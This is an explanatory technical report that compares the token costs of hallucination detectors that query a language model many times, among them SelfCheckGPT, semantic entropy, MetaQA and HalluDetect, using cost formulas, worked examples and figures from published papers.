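# The token cost of hallucination detectors that query a model many times

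## What are multi-query hallucination detectors, and how is their cost counted?

A multi-query hallucination detector is a program that checks a language model's answer by making several further model calls about that answer. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently whether or not what they write is true. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) defines a hallucination as output that is factually incorrect, inconsistent in meaning, or unsupported by the context or by real-world knowledge. Here the word is used slightly more narrowly to mean a fluent statement that is false or unsupported.

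Models read and write text in tokens, which are pieces of words, often three or four characters long. The text given to a model is the prompt. The model builds its answer one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to those probabilities. Temperature controls how random the draw is. Near 0, the model almost always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt gives nearly the same answer every time. At 1, the model draws from the unchanged probabilities, and the answers vary more.

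In this report, the base response is the answer being checked. A sample is another answer to the same prompt, generated with some randomness. A verification call prompts a model to judge a statement, for example by deciding whether it is true.

### Three designs

Suppose someone asks a model "What is the capital of France?" and the base response is "Paris".

One way to check a model's answer is to ask the same question again and compare the responses. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) drew 20 samples at temperature 1.0 and scored each sentence of the base response by how inconsistent it was with them. An answer of "Paris" looks safe if the samples also say Paris, and risky if they name several different cities. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which groups the samples by meaning and then measures how widely they are spread across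 the groups.

The grouping matters because one meaning can be worded in many ways. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model gives "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Entropy is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over the possible answers, so it is 0.94 if all three strings count as different. Merging the two Paris answers into one meaning with probability 0.9 lowers the entropy to 0.33. To decide which answers to merge, the method uses an entailment model, a small model that classifies whether one text implies or contradicts another (a task called natural language inference, or NLI). Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other.

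*Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector called MetaQA. The model writes several restatements of the base response ("France has Paris as its capital") and several negations ("Paris is not the capital of France"), then judges each one in a separate verification call. A "no" to a restatement or a "yes" to a negation adds 1 to the risk score, "not sure" adds 0.5, and the detector averages the results.

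A third design, used for long answers, splits the text into claims and checks each one. According to *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), correct text hides an isolated error when a detector scores the whole answer at once. From a paragraph about France, for example, the detector would extract the claim "Paris is the capital of France." In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), an LLM writes six questions that the claim might answer, and the original model answers each question three times. For each question, the detector then computes semantic entropy over the three answers and the original claim.

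Asking a model the same question repeatedly can miss errors that it makes consistently, which is the reason for rewording. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method, semantic entropy, to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily with the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may name the right protein variant on one run and a wrong one on the next. Repeated sampling exposes this inconsistency, but it is much less effective when the model has learned an error from its training data and repeats it every time. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a model answered that humans typically use about 10% of their brains. Most of the samples repeated the myth, so SelfCheckGPT gave a risk score of only 0.2, while MetaQA's verdicts on the rewordings produced 0.75. This is a single example chosen by MetaQA's developers,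 but Farquhar and colleagues also say that semantic entropy can't be expected to catch consistent errors.

### Why people use them

The main attraction of these detectors is that they can work without a reference database. A fact-checker that looks things up can assess only the facts in its source, and Yang and colleagues also cite privacy and delay as drawbacks. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) call methods "zero-resource" if they need no source documents, known correct answers or internet access. Not every claim-splitting system qualifies, since the one in *Decomposed Entailment* compares each claim with a source text. That system therefore suits document summaries better than open questions.

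Many multi-query detectors also need only the model's text. Detectors that make fewer queries often read token probabilities or internal activations, which may not be available to customers who use a model through a company's interface. GPT-4 did not expose its output probabilities when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, so they used a "discrete" version of semantic entropy that counts how many samples fall into each group. They found that it performed about as well as the version with probabilities.

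Papers use inconsistent labels for the model access a detector needs. A method that needs only text is always called "black-box", but Bouchard and Chauhan call a method that needs token probabilities "white-box", while *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors, calls it "gray-box" and uses "white-box" for methods that need hidden states or attention maps.

Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT also need no labelled examples of hallucinations. A classifier trained on such examples can do well on questions like those it was trained on, but Farquhar and colleagues found that their classifier did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset.

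### What there is to count

The simplest unit is the call, one request to a model. Calls are easy to count, but a method can add computation without making extra calls. *HalluSAE* (2026), which presents a detector that reads a model's internal activations, lists its method at one pass through the model but 2.3 times the computation of ordinary generation: 1.0 for the generation itself, 0.8 for extracting features and 0.5 for the classifier that uses them.

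Tokens are a finer unit, divided into input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Verification calls tend to be nearly all input, because the prompt contains both the instructions and the material to be judged, while the verdict is short. In *HalluJudge* (2026), which tests LLM verdicts on computer-generated code-review comments, the simplest prompt took 2,784 to 3,315 input tokens on average and only 81 to 89 output tokens, so about 97% of the tokens were input. *Can a Small Model Learn to Look Before It Leaps?* (2025) reports a less lopsided split of 2,819 input tokens and 389 output tokens per query. The split affects the bill because an output token costs four times as much as an input token at the prices that paper lists.

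Auxiliary models add further work. Kuhn and colleagues argue that their entailment model is so much smaller than the main model that comparing two answers takes less time than generating a single token. Farquhar and colleagues also tried a small entailment model. They used it for biographies but chose GPT-3.5, a general-purpose LLM, for sentence-length answers. So "semantic entropy with ten samples" can mean ten generations plus either negligible comparisons or a series of further LLM calls.

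*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) separately counts extra generations from the original model, generations from a separate model, and "semantic comparisons". This is more informative than a single number, though the third count still combines different kinds of work, such as a small entailment model comparing two sentences and an LLM deciding whether two programs behave identically. The counts also have to be interpreted alongside answer length, since the long answers in that study averaged about 32 claims each.

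Users notice elapsed time, but it is the hardest measure of cost to compare across papers. Li and colleagues time each detector on a fixed number of answers with fixed hardware, and their comparison of cost with accuracy includes the time spent producing the samples. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports "warm" latency when comparing methods, which excludes the time spent reading the model's hidden states, a step the methods share. *HALT* (2026) gives no times, on the grounds that hardware, batch size and serving software would make comparisons misleading. That seems defensible, but it gives little help to a reader who has a deadline of two seconds.

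### One method, several costs

SelfCheckGPT is a common baseline, so its reported cost shows how far the choice of unit can move the result.

| Source | What it counts | Figure for SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Manakul and colleagues | Price of the yes/no verdicts on 1,908 sentences | About $200 with GPT-3, $20 with ChatGPT |
| *HALT* | Extra generations, with entailment checks on top | 20 per answer |
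| *PARALLAX* | Extra model calls, and GPU time on a 70-billion-parameter model | 10 calls, about ten minutes per prompt |
| *HalluSAE* | Passes through the model, one per sample | 5 or 10 times ordinary generation |
| Yang and colleagues | Tokens per question | About 18 to 22 times the base response |

These papers' cost figures differ partly because some assume 20 samples and others assume five or ten. They also differ because the name "SelfCheckGPT" covers five ways of comparing the samples with the base response. The one that needs the least computation counts words. The one that was most accurate in the original tests queries an LLM once for each pairing of a sentence with a sample, to check whether the sample supports the sentence.

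The first row shows how much that choice matters. With 1,908 sentences and 20 samples, the LLM variant needs 38,160 verdicts. At GPT-3's price of $0.020 per 1,000 tokens, the estimated $200 buys 10 million tokens, or roughly 260 per verdict. That estimate excludes generating the samples. Generating 20 samples for each of the 238 passages, at about the passages' average length of 185 tokens, would add only about 0.9 million tokens. Counting only the extra generations therefore misses about nine-tenths of this variant's tokens. Using a small entailment model for the verdicts would eliminate the 10 million LLM tokens without changing the number of samples.

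### The cost ratio

To put detectors on one scale, the sections that follow use the cost ratio:

cost ratio = tokens used by the detector ÷ tokens used by the base response

The token counts for the detector and the base response both include input and output. For the base response, these are the prompt and the generated answer. The detector's count excludes the base response, which the user would have generated anyway, so total token use is (cost ratio + 1) times that of the base response.

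If the prompt about France takes 20 tokens and the answer takes 5, the base cost is 25 tokens. A detector that draws ten samples of the same length reads the prompt ten times and writes ten answers, using 250 tokens. Its cost ratio is 10, and the whole process uses 11 times the tokens of the base response alone. If an LLM compares the samples, its tokens are added to the numerator and raise the ratio. The ratio doesn't include the work of a small entailment model used for the same purpose, so that work needs to be reported separately.

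Papers don't always make clear whether a detector's cost includes the base response, the "plus one". *HalluSAE* includes it in the 2.3 reported for its own method, but lists SelfCheckGPT with five samples at 5.0, when five samples plus the base response would make 6.0. Yang and colleagues give the base response its own column and divide the detector's tokens by it, which fits the definition above, but they don't specify whether the detector's column also includes the base response. The difference is about 5% at ratios near 20, which hardly matters, but it could change the verdict on a detector that makes one or two short calls.

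### AUROC

A comparison of detectors has to include detection quality as well as token use, because a detector that uses few tokens may also perform poorly. The usual measure of detection quality is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one.

A detector's AUROC is the share of pairs of one wrong and one right answer in which the wrong answer gets the higher risk score. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which makes six pairs. The 0.9 is higher than all three right answers' scores, and the 0.4 is higher than two of them. The detector orders five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

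AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on where someone sets the alarm threshold. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors but less helpful for running one, since whoever deploys a detector has to pick a threshold and accept the false alarms it produces. Yang and colleagues instead report precision (the share of flagged answers that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong answers that are flagged) at a fixed threshold. Manakul and colleagues use the area under the precision-recall curve, whose baseline depends on the data. About 73% of their sentences contained errors, so random guessing scores about 0.73 at finding them. An AUROC of 0.73 would be respectable, so it is worth checking which curve a paper uses before comparing its numbers with another's.

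## How many tokens do they use compared with the answer they check?

In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, the multi-query detectors MetaQA and SelfCheckGPT used about 14 to 22 times as many tokens as the short factual answers they checked. That ratio depends heavily on how short the answers were. A detector for long legal conversations used only 2.5 times as many tokens as the chatbot it checked.

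### The MetaQA experiment

In MetaQA, the model answers the question under instructions to be brief and condenses its reply into a short sentence, because long-winded answers interfere with the later steps. The model then generates all the restatements of that sentence from one prompt, as a numbered list, and all the negations from another. Yang and colleagues call both kinds mutations. Each of these two prompts is more than 100 words long, including a worked example. Once the model has judged each mutation, MetaQA flags the base response if the average risk score is at least 0.5.

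The model sometimes writes a mutation incorrectly. In the example about the brain, one supposed negation was that 90% of the brain typically goes unused, which repeats the 10% myth. The model correctly rejected it, but MetaQA counts a rejected negation as support for the base response, so the mistake lowered the risk score.

The test used 1,582 questions from three datasets. Of these, 817 came from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and Yang and colleagues added missing or newer correct answers to 238 of them. Another 610 came from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The remaining 155 came from FreshQA, which tests up-to-date knowledge and includes questions with false premises. HotpotQA has about 113,000 questions, and token use was one reason for taking only 610. At the average token use per question with GPT-3.5, running MetaQA on all 113,000 would have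 taken about 181 million tokens.

The four models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, which newer models have since replaced. The table shows detection results at the 0.5 threshold, averaged over the three datasets. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

| Model | Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | MetaQA | 0.699 | 0.504 | 0.584 |
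| GPT-4o | SelfCheckGPT | 0.625 | 0.306 | 0.403 |
| GPT-3.5 | MetaQA | 0.615 | 0.686 | 0.644 |
| GPT-3.5 | SelfCheckGPT | 0.654 | 0.377 | 0.455 |
| Llama3 | MetaQA | 0.717 | 0.432 | 0.589 |
| Llama3 | SelfCheckGPT | 0.584 | 0.376 | 0.449 |
| Mistral | MetaQA | 0.615 | 0.328 | 0.427 |
| Mistral | SelfCheckGPT | 0.521 | 0.147 | 0.229 |

MetaQA had the higher F1 with every model, and the biggest gain was usually in recall. It still missed about half of GPT-4o's wrong answers and two-thirds of Mistral's.

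The paper's abstract is less reliable than its table. According to the abstract, MetaQA's F1 lead ranges from 0.154 to 0.368 and its precision is higher with all four models. In the table, the average F1 lead ranges from 0.140 to 0.198, and SelfCheckGPT has better precision with GPT-3.5. The table also lists an F1 of 0.567 for MetaQA with Llama3 on HotpotQA, but the listed precision of 0.712 and recall of 0.259 give an F1 of 0.38. Using 0.38 would lower MetaQA's average F1 with Llama3 to about 0.53, which is still higher than SelfCheckGPT's.

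A bigger worry is that the temperature at which SelfCheckGPT drew its samples is unclear. Yang and colleagues say that SelfCheckGPT performed best at 0.5 in preliminary trials, but also that they set every model to 0.1 in all experiments. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which later tested both detectors, took the setting to be 0.5. If it was 0.1, the samples would have been nearly identical, and SelfCheckGPT would have had little inconsistency to find. Part of MetaQA's lead could then come from the setting. Token counts should be much less sensitive to it, since temperature mostly changes which words a model writes rather than the length of a short answer.

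### Tokens per question

Yang and colleagues report the average tokens per question for each model. The ratios and savings below follow from their averages.

| Model | Base response | MetaQA | SelfCheckGPT | MetaQA ÷ base | SelfCheckGPT ÷ base | MetaQA's saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 101.37 | 1,604.38 | 1,812.98 | 15.8 | 17.9 | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 103.85 | 1,585.90 | 1,887.67 | 15.3 | 18.2 | 16% |
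| Llama3 | 128.12 | 1,820.96 | 2,490.59 | 14.2 | 19.4 | 27% |
| Mistral | 111.97 | 1,749.71 | 2,499.29 | 15.6 | 22.3 | 30% |

MetaQA used somewhat fewer tokens than SelfCheckGPT with the two OpenAI models, and the difference was larger with the two open-weight models. With all four models, both detectors used many times more tokens than the answer they checked.

The original table also has a row labelled "growth rate", which is easy to misread. For MetaQA with GPT-3.5 it lists 1,582.70%, which is the ratio of the total to the base (1,604.38 / 101.37 = 15.83). The increase over the base is 1,482.7%. A growth rate of 1,582.70% would mean a total of 16.8 times the base.

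Yang and colleagues don't state how many samples SelfCheckGPT drew. A ratio between about 18 and 22 would fit either 20 samples, each about as long as the base response, with no LLM calls to compare them, or ten samples with an LLM verdict on each. With GPT-3.5, ten samples of about 101 tokens each would leave roughly 800 tokens for the verdicts. That is 80 per verdict, which is plausible for comparing two short sentences. Converting the ratio into tokens per sample would therefore require guessing.

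Yang and colleagues recommend ten mutations, but their algorithm generates a set number for each relation (restatement or negation), so "ten" could mean ten or twenty in total. In the example about the brain, the listed verdicts add up to 7.5 points and the final score is 0.75, which fits ten in total, five of each kind. MetaQA would then make 12 calls after the base response, two to write the mutations and ten to judge them. With GPT-3.5, those calls would average 134 tokens each, about a third more than the base response, so together they use nearly 16 times as many tokens as the base response.

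If the detectors' totals already include the base response, every ratio drops by 1, giving about 13 to 15 for MetaQA and 17 to 21 for SelfCheckGPT.

The base averages 101 to 128 tokens, while a one-sentence question and a one-sentence answer might take 40 together. Instructions to the model, or a longer first reply that it then condensed, probably account for most of the difference. Dividing by the question and final answer alone would more than double the ratios.

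### A long conversation with a low ratio

*HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for a chatbot that advises Indian consumers on legal complaints. The chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Its basic version makes two model calls per reply. The first rewrites the user's latest message so it makes sense on its own, and the second writes the reply from the message, the conversation so far and the four most relevant passages in a legal library.

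HalluDetect retrieves twice as many passages and has a model summarise the earlier conversation. The model then lists the statements in the reply that look unsupported, with a reason for each. Another call scores each statement for severity from 1 to 5, and the detector discards anything below 4. For one reply about consumer courts in the state of Tripura, the first list included a polite offer of further help and two phone numbers that were not in the retrieved documents. The detector discarded the offer, which scored 1, and kept the phone numbers, which scored 5.

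HalluDetect makes 23 passes through the model per conversation, about twice as many calls as MetaQA makes per question. Yet its token ratio is far lower than MetaQA's. The chatbot uses 27,538 tokens per conversation and HalluDetect uses 69,402, or 2.52 times as many. Anaokar and colleagues describe that multiple as the detector's overhead, so the chatbot and detector together would use about 3.5 times the chatbot's tokens.

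HalluDetect uses only about 2.5 times as many tokens as the chatbot it checks, because the chatbot already uses many. The chatbot makes 11 passes through the model per conversation, at about 2,500 tokens each, since every reply involves reading legal passages and earlier messages. HalluDetect makes 2.1 times as many passes, and each averages about 3,000 tokens, or 1.2 times as many as a chatbot pass.

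If a detector's instructions and verdicts take a fixed number of tokens, the ratio of tokens in the check to tokens in the base response falls as the base response gets longer. Suppose the instructions and verdicts take 1,200 tokens, and the detector also reads the base response, prompt included, twice. If the base response takes 100 tokens, the check takes 1,400, a ratio of 14. If the base response takes 5,000 tokens, the check takes 11,200, a ratio of about 2.2.

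A detector with a lower ratio can still use more tokens. The conversations in Anaokar and colleagues' test set average 7.39 turns, so HalluDetect uses around 9,400 tokens per turn. That is nearly six times what MetaQA used per question with GPT-3.5, even though HalluDetect has the lower ratio.

The choice of denominator matters even more for HalluDetect than for MetaQA. HalluDetect uses about 54 times as many tokens as the visible text of a conversation, which averages 1,283 tokens. The cost ratio uses a larger denominator that includes the retrieved passages, because the chatbot has to process them whether or not anyone checks its reply. Comparing HalluDetect with MetaQA is fair only if both denominators include the same kinds of tokens.

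### When sampling repeats a long prompt

Long prompts lower the ratio only for detectors that can leave the original prompt out of most of their calls. A detector that draws 20 full samples has a ratio near 20 whether the base response takes 100 tokens or 5,000.

The later test of MetaQA and SelfCheckGPT by Nguyen Tung and colleagues gives some evidence of this. They ran both detectors, along with DrHall, on 1,756 explanations from three systems that use LLMs to repair faulty programs. DrHall repeats the original answer to the model, then asks a single question, "Is this statement not true?"

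| Repair system | Explanations | SelfCheckGPT, million tokens | MetaQA, million tokens | DrHall, million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkRepair | 431 | 13.85 | 6.61 | 0.46 |
| ReInFix | 711 | 32.93 | 12.10 | 0.80 |
| MORepair | 614 | 14.43 | 11.01 | 0.92 |

MetaQA used 24% to 63% fewer tokens than SelfCheckGPT, a wider range than on the factual questions. The gap was largest for ReInFix, a system in which the model searches for useful code and other material during a repair. Input made up 92% of SelfCheckGPT's tokens on ReInFix, which Nguyen Tung and colleagues attribute to the design of ReInFix's query. SelfCheckGPT repeats that query for every sample, whereas MetaQA works from the finished explanation. For MORepair, where SelfCheckGPT used much less input, MetaQA saved only 24%.

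The table leaves out the tokens that the repair systems used to produce the explanations, so these totals can't be turned into ratios of detector tokens to explanation tokens. But on the same material, MetaQA used 12 to 15 times as many tokens as DrHall, almost as large a gap as the one between MetaQA and the base response on factual questions.

The extra tokens did very little to help detection in this test. Nguyen Tung and colleagues score detectors with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. MetaQA scored −0.02 on ThinkRepair, 0.16 on ReInFix and −0.01 on MORepair. SelfCheckGPT scored slightly higher on all three, at 0.05, 0.17 and 0.09, and DrHall also beat MetaQA on MORepair with 0.08. So MetaQA's lead on factual questions didn't carry over to explanations of code, where rewording a mistaken explanation tends to preserve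 the mistake.

Nguyen Tung and colleagues proposed their own detector, MetaReJ, which asks the model to explain repairs to altered versions of the faulty program and then checks whether those explanations apply to the original. It scored 0.34 to 0.43, using about as many tokens as SelfCheckGPT on ThinkRepair, fewer on ReInFix and more on MORepair. They write that MetaReJ uses "0.92 times more tokens" than MetaQA, which here does mean an increase of 92%, or 1.92 times as many tokens. Yang and colleagues would have listed this as a growth rate of 192%.

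### Why one multiple can't describe them all

Token use depends on the number of calls as well as the length of each prompt. Sampling detectors used five extra generations per answer in Li and colleagues' benchmark, compared with the 20 that Manakul and colleagues used for SelfCheckGPT. Other designs need more calls than SelfCheckGPT does. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) presents a detector that breaks an answer into individual facts and checks each one. The detector uses two calls to identify the entities and relations in the answer, then one call per sentence to extract the facts. An eight-sentence answer, the average length of the biographies in Manakul and colleagues' test, would need ten calls before the detector had checked anything. The developers say they did not optimise token use and that merging some steps could reduce the number of calls.

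A detector that makes few calls can still use many tokens. A single call with the simplest prompt in *HalluJudge* uses roughly 3,000 tokens, more than MetaQA uses in all its calls for a factual question.

The 14-to-22 range therefore applies to two detectors checking base responses of about 100 to 130 tokens. MetaQA's ratio of about 15 is a poor estimate for a chatbot that reads several thousand tokens of documents before each reply. A ratio of about 20 is still a reasonable estimate for a detector that draws 20 full samples, which adds up to a very large number of tokens when prompts are that long.

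## Why does the cost grow with samples, verifications and answer length?

A detector's token use is the number of calls it makes multiplied by the average length of a call. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so each call has to contain all the text it needs. Token use grows in proportion to the answer's length if a longer answer only makes each call longer, but roughly with the square of that length if it also leads to more calls.

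Six quantities determine most of the cost:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *P* | Tokens in the prompt |
| *L* | Tokens in the answer |
| *S* | Sentences in the answer |
| *l* | Tokens per sentence, so *L* = *S* × *l* |
| *N* | Samples the detector draws |
| *t* | Tokens of instructions in a verification call |

The base response costs *P* + *L*.

### Drawing the samples

SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy both start by sending the original prompt to the model *N* more times. Each time, the model processes *P* prompt tokens and generates about *L* answer tokens, so the samples use about *N*(*P* + *L*) tokens. That is about *N* times as many as the base response uses, however long the prompt and answer are.

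As a running example, suppose the prompt has 30 tokens, each sentence of the answer has 70, and the detector draws ten samples. A verification call has 40 tokens of instructions and a one-token verdict. These numbers are illustrative. A one-sentence answer then uses 100 tokens, including the prompt, and its samples use 1,000. A five-sentence answer uses 380, and its samples use 3,800. Some providers charge less for rereading a prompt, but this doesn't change the number of tokens.

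### SelfCheckGPT's verdicts

In the prompted variant of SelfCheckGPT, an LLM compares every sentence of the base response with every sample, one pair per verification call. The prompt contains one whole sample as context, then the sentence, then a question about whether the context supports it. "Yes" scores 0, "no" scores 1 and anything else scores 0.5. The sentence's risk score is its average over the samples, so a sentence giving a birth date that 14 of 20 samples fail to support would score 0.7. Manakul and colleagues found that GPT-3 answered yes or no 98% of the time, so it is reasonable to assume that each verdict takes one token.

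The detector makes *N* × *S* of these calls. Each reads a sample, a sentence and the instructions, and writes one token:

verification cost = *N* × *S* × (*L* + *l* + *t* + 1)

Replacing *L* with *S* × *l* gives:

verification cost = *N* × (*S*²*l* + *S*(*l* + *t* + 1))

The *S*² appears because a longer answer has more sentences to check, and the samples that each check has to read are longer too. In the running example:

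| Sentences | Base response | Samples | Verdicts | Total extra tokens | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,810 | 2,810 | 28 |
| 5 | 380 | 3,800 | 23,050 | 26,850 | 71 |
| 10 | 730 | 7,300 | 81,100 | 88,400 | 121 |

Going from five sentences to ten nearly doubles the base response but multiplies the verdict tokens by 3.5. The detector checks each sentence against *N* whole samples, and reading each sample takes about as many tokens as the base response. Each additional sentence therefore adds about *N* to the cost ratio, or about 10 here.

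The result also depends on the length of the instructions. With 400 tokens of instructions instead of 40, the five-sentence check would use another 18,000 tokens and its ratio would rise from 71 to 118. Long instructions are common. *HalluJudge* tested four prompting strategies and attributes most of the difference in their token use to the length of the instructions and of the model's output.

The formula fits the original experiment fairly well. It gives about 229 tokens per verdict, based on 185 for the sample, about 23 for the sentence and roughly 20 for the prompt template. The cost estimate by Manakul and colleagues implies roughly 260.

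For a single passage, the 20 samples and the verdicts would take about 40,000 tokens, more than 200 times as many as the base response. That is about ten times the ratio that Yang and colleagues measured for SelfCheckGPT. The answers they tested were short sentences, so there was much less to check and each sample was short.

The other variants of SelfCheckGPT avoid the LLM verdicts. One uses DeBERTa, a small entailment model, to estimate the probability that a sample contradicts a sentence. It still makes *N* × *S* comparisons and reads a whole sample each time, so the small model's work also grows with the square of the answer length. The LLM's token count stays at *N*(*P* + *L*). The variant that counts words needs no neural network after sampling. It gives a sentence a high risk score if one of its words rarely appears in the samples.

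Even the LLM variant could avoid token use that grows with the square of the answer's length. A prompt could include one sample and then list all the sentences to check against it, so that the model reads each sample only once. The verdicts would take *N*(2*L* + *t* + *S*) tokens, or 7,450 instead of 23,050 for the five-sentence answer. But the model would see its earlier verdicts while writing later ones, which could bias them. Yang and colleagues verify each of MetaQA's rewordings separately to reduce this kind of bias.

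### Semantic entropy's comparisons

Semantic entropy also needs *N* samples, but it compares whole answers with one another. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten samples at temperature 1, plus one answer at temperature 0.1 as the base response.

After sampling, the only extra model work is grouping the answers by meaning, because computing the entropy from the groups is simple arithmetic. Each comparison takes two entailment tests, one in each direction. Both are needed because "1 October 1998" implies "1998", but "1998" doesn't imply "1 October 1998". In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the detector put these two answers to a question about a launch date in separate groups and therefore treated the model as uncertain, although the answers were compatible.

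Testing every pair of *N* samples in both directions takes *N*(*N* − 1) tests, which is 20 tests for five samples, 90 for ten and 380 for 20.

Kuhn and colleagues reduce the number of tests by comparing each new sample with only one sample from each existing group. If all ten samples mean the same thing, there is only one group, so the detector makes nine comparisons, or 18 tests. If all ten differ, it still runs 90 tests.

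If the *N* samples have *K* different meanings, the number of tests is highest when the first *K* samples all differ and every later sample matches the last representative it is compared with. The first *K* samples then need *K*(*K* − 1) tests and each of the other *N* − *K* needs 2*K*, so the total is at most *K*(2*N* − *K* − 1).

Kuhn and colleagues counted the meanings in ten samples from a 30-billion-parameter model. They used CoQA, whose questions are about a supplied passage, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the model answered from memory. Applying the formula to their averages gives these upper limits:

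| Questions | Average number of meanings | Entailment tests, at most |
|---|---|---|
| CoQA, answered correctly | 1.27 | about 23 |
| CoQA, answered incorrectly | 1.77 | about 30 |
| TriviaQA, answered correctly | 1.89 | about 32 |
| TriviaQA, answered incorrectly | 3.89 | about 59 |

Wrong answers take more tests because their samples spread over more meanings, but even these need far fewer than 90 on average.

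The shortcut assumes that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Entailment models make mistakes, so the groups can depend on the order in which the samples arrive. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this but noticed no problem in practice. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) still uses the method, comparing each answer with one representative per group in both directions. It pools answers from several models and several clarifications of the same question, which makes the saving more important. Three models, four clarifications and five draws of each would produce 60 answers, and comparing every pair in both directions would take 3,540 tests.

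These tests use the main model's tokens only if the main model performs them. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, which they say has 1.5 billion parameters. *HALT* gives its size as about 400 million, which would mean the tests need even less compute.

*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) also concludes that generation accounts for most of the cost. Although the number of comparisons grows with the square of *N* and generation grows only with *N* × *L*, the entailment model is small and can process many pairs at once. Li and colleagues likewise found in their benchmark that collecting the evidence often accounts for most of a detector's cost.

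Detectors can also avoid pairwise tests altogether. *HEDGE* (2025), which covers models that answer questions about images, offers a version that converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. This takes one pass through a small model per answer, and comparing the lists takes simple arithmetic.

The token cost is much higher when an LLM does the entailment tests, as GPT-3.5 did for sentence-length answers in the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues. Their prompt contains the question, both answers and the instructions, which in the running example take 30, 140 and 40 tokens. With one token of output, each test uses 211 tokens. If all the samples agree, the 18 tests would use 3,798 tokens, and if they all differ, the 90 tests would use 18,990. With the samples included, the cost ratio would be between 48 and 200, compared with 10 for a small entailment model.

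*A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) presents a method in which the number of comparisons always grows quadratically with the number of samples. An LLM scores every pair of samples in both directions, and the grouping step uses all of these scores, so comparing samples only with group representatives would leave some scores missing. The paper points out that the calls can run in parallel. That would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the number of tokens.

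P(True), a baseline in both semantic entropy papers, puts all the samples into a single prompt, followed by the base response, and asks the model whether the base response is true. In the running example, this final call would take 841 tokens, for a total ratio of about 18. But the method works better when the prompt also contains solved examples, each with its own list of samples. At about 800 tokens each, 20 examples would add 16,000 tokens. Farquhar and colleagues sometimes had to use fewer because 20 didn't fit in the model's input.

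### Rewording and verifying

MetaQA's cost grows linearly with the number of rewordings because it never compares one rewording with another. Suppose it uses *k* rewordings of *r* tokens each, and *g* tokens of instructions for writing them. It makes two calls to write the restatements and the negations, and both calls read the prompt and the base response. The model then reads each rewording once more in its own verification call:

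cost = 2(*g* + *P* + *L*) + *k*(2*r* + *t* + 1)

The *r* counts twice because the model writes the rewording and later reads it. The verification calls leave out the original prompt and the other rewordings, so adding an eleventh rewording doesn't increase the number of tokens used for the first ten.

If the writing instructions take 150 tokens and each rewording takes 70, the running example uses 2,310 tokens with ten rewordings, a ratio of 23, and 4,120 tokens with twenty, a ratio of 41. Each rewording adds 181 tokens. MetaQA's measured ratios of about 14 to 16 are lower, probably because its rewordings were much shorter than 70 tokens.

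MetaQA's token use grows linearly with the number of rewordings, but not necessarily with the length of the answer. Someone adapting MetaQA to long answers might reword each sentence separately and include the full answer in every writing prompt for context. The number of writing prompts and the length of each would then both grow with the answer, so token use would again include a term that grows with the square of the answer's length.

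### Checking a long answer claim by claim

For long answers, the detector from Farquhar and colleagues uses six targeted questions about each claim and averages the semantic entropy over them. Regenerating each sentence and comparing the results wouldn't work, because one version of a biography's next sentence might describe the person's family and another their profession. The samples would then differ even if the model could reliably state both facts.

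One call lists the claims in the answer. Each claim then needs two calls to write six questions, three per call, and 18 calls to answer each question three times. Checking an answer with *C* claims therefore takes 1 + 20*C* calls. The test set had 150 claims in 21 biographies that averaged only 442 characters. That is about seven claims per biography, so checking one took about 144 calls.

Each of the 18 answering prompts includes the user's original question, all the text before the claim, the new question and the instructions. If each call uses about 150 tokens, which seems plausible for biographies this short, these calls alone use 2,700 tokens per claim and about 19,000 per biography, well over 100 times the length of the base response.

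A longer answer has more claims, and the later claims have more text before them. The detector sends this preceding text, which averages about half the answer, 20 times per claim. For an answer of *L* tokens with *C* claims, that adds about 10 × *C* × *L* tokens. Doubling the length of the answer roughly doubles both *C* and *L*, so this part of the token count roughly quadruples. For a short biography, the fixed instructions make up much of each prompt, so the growth is closer to linear.

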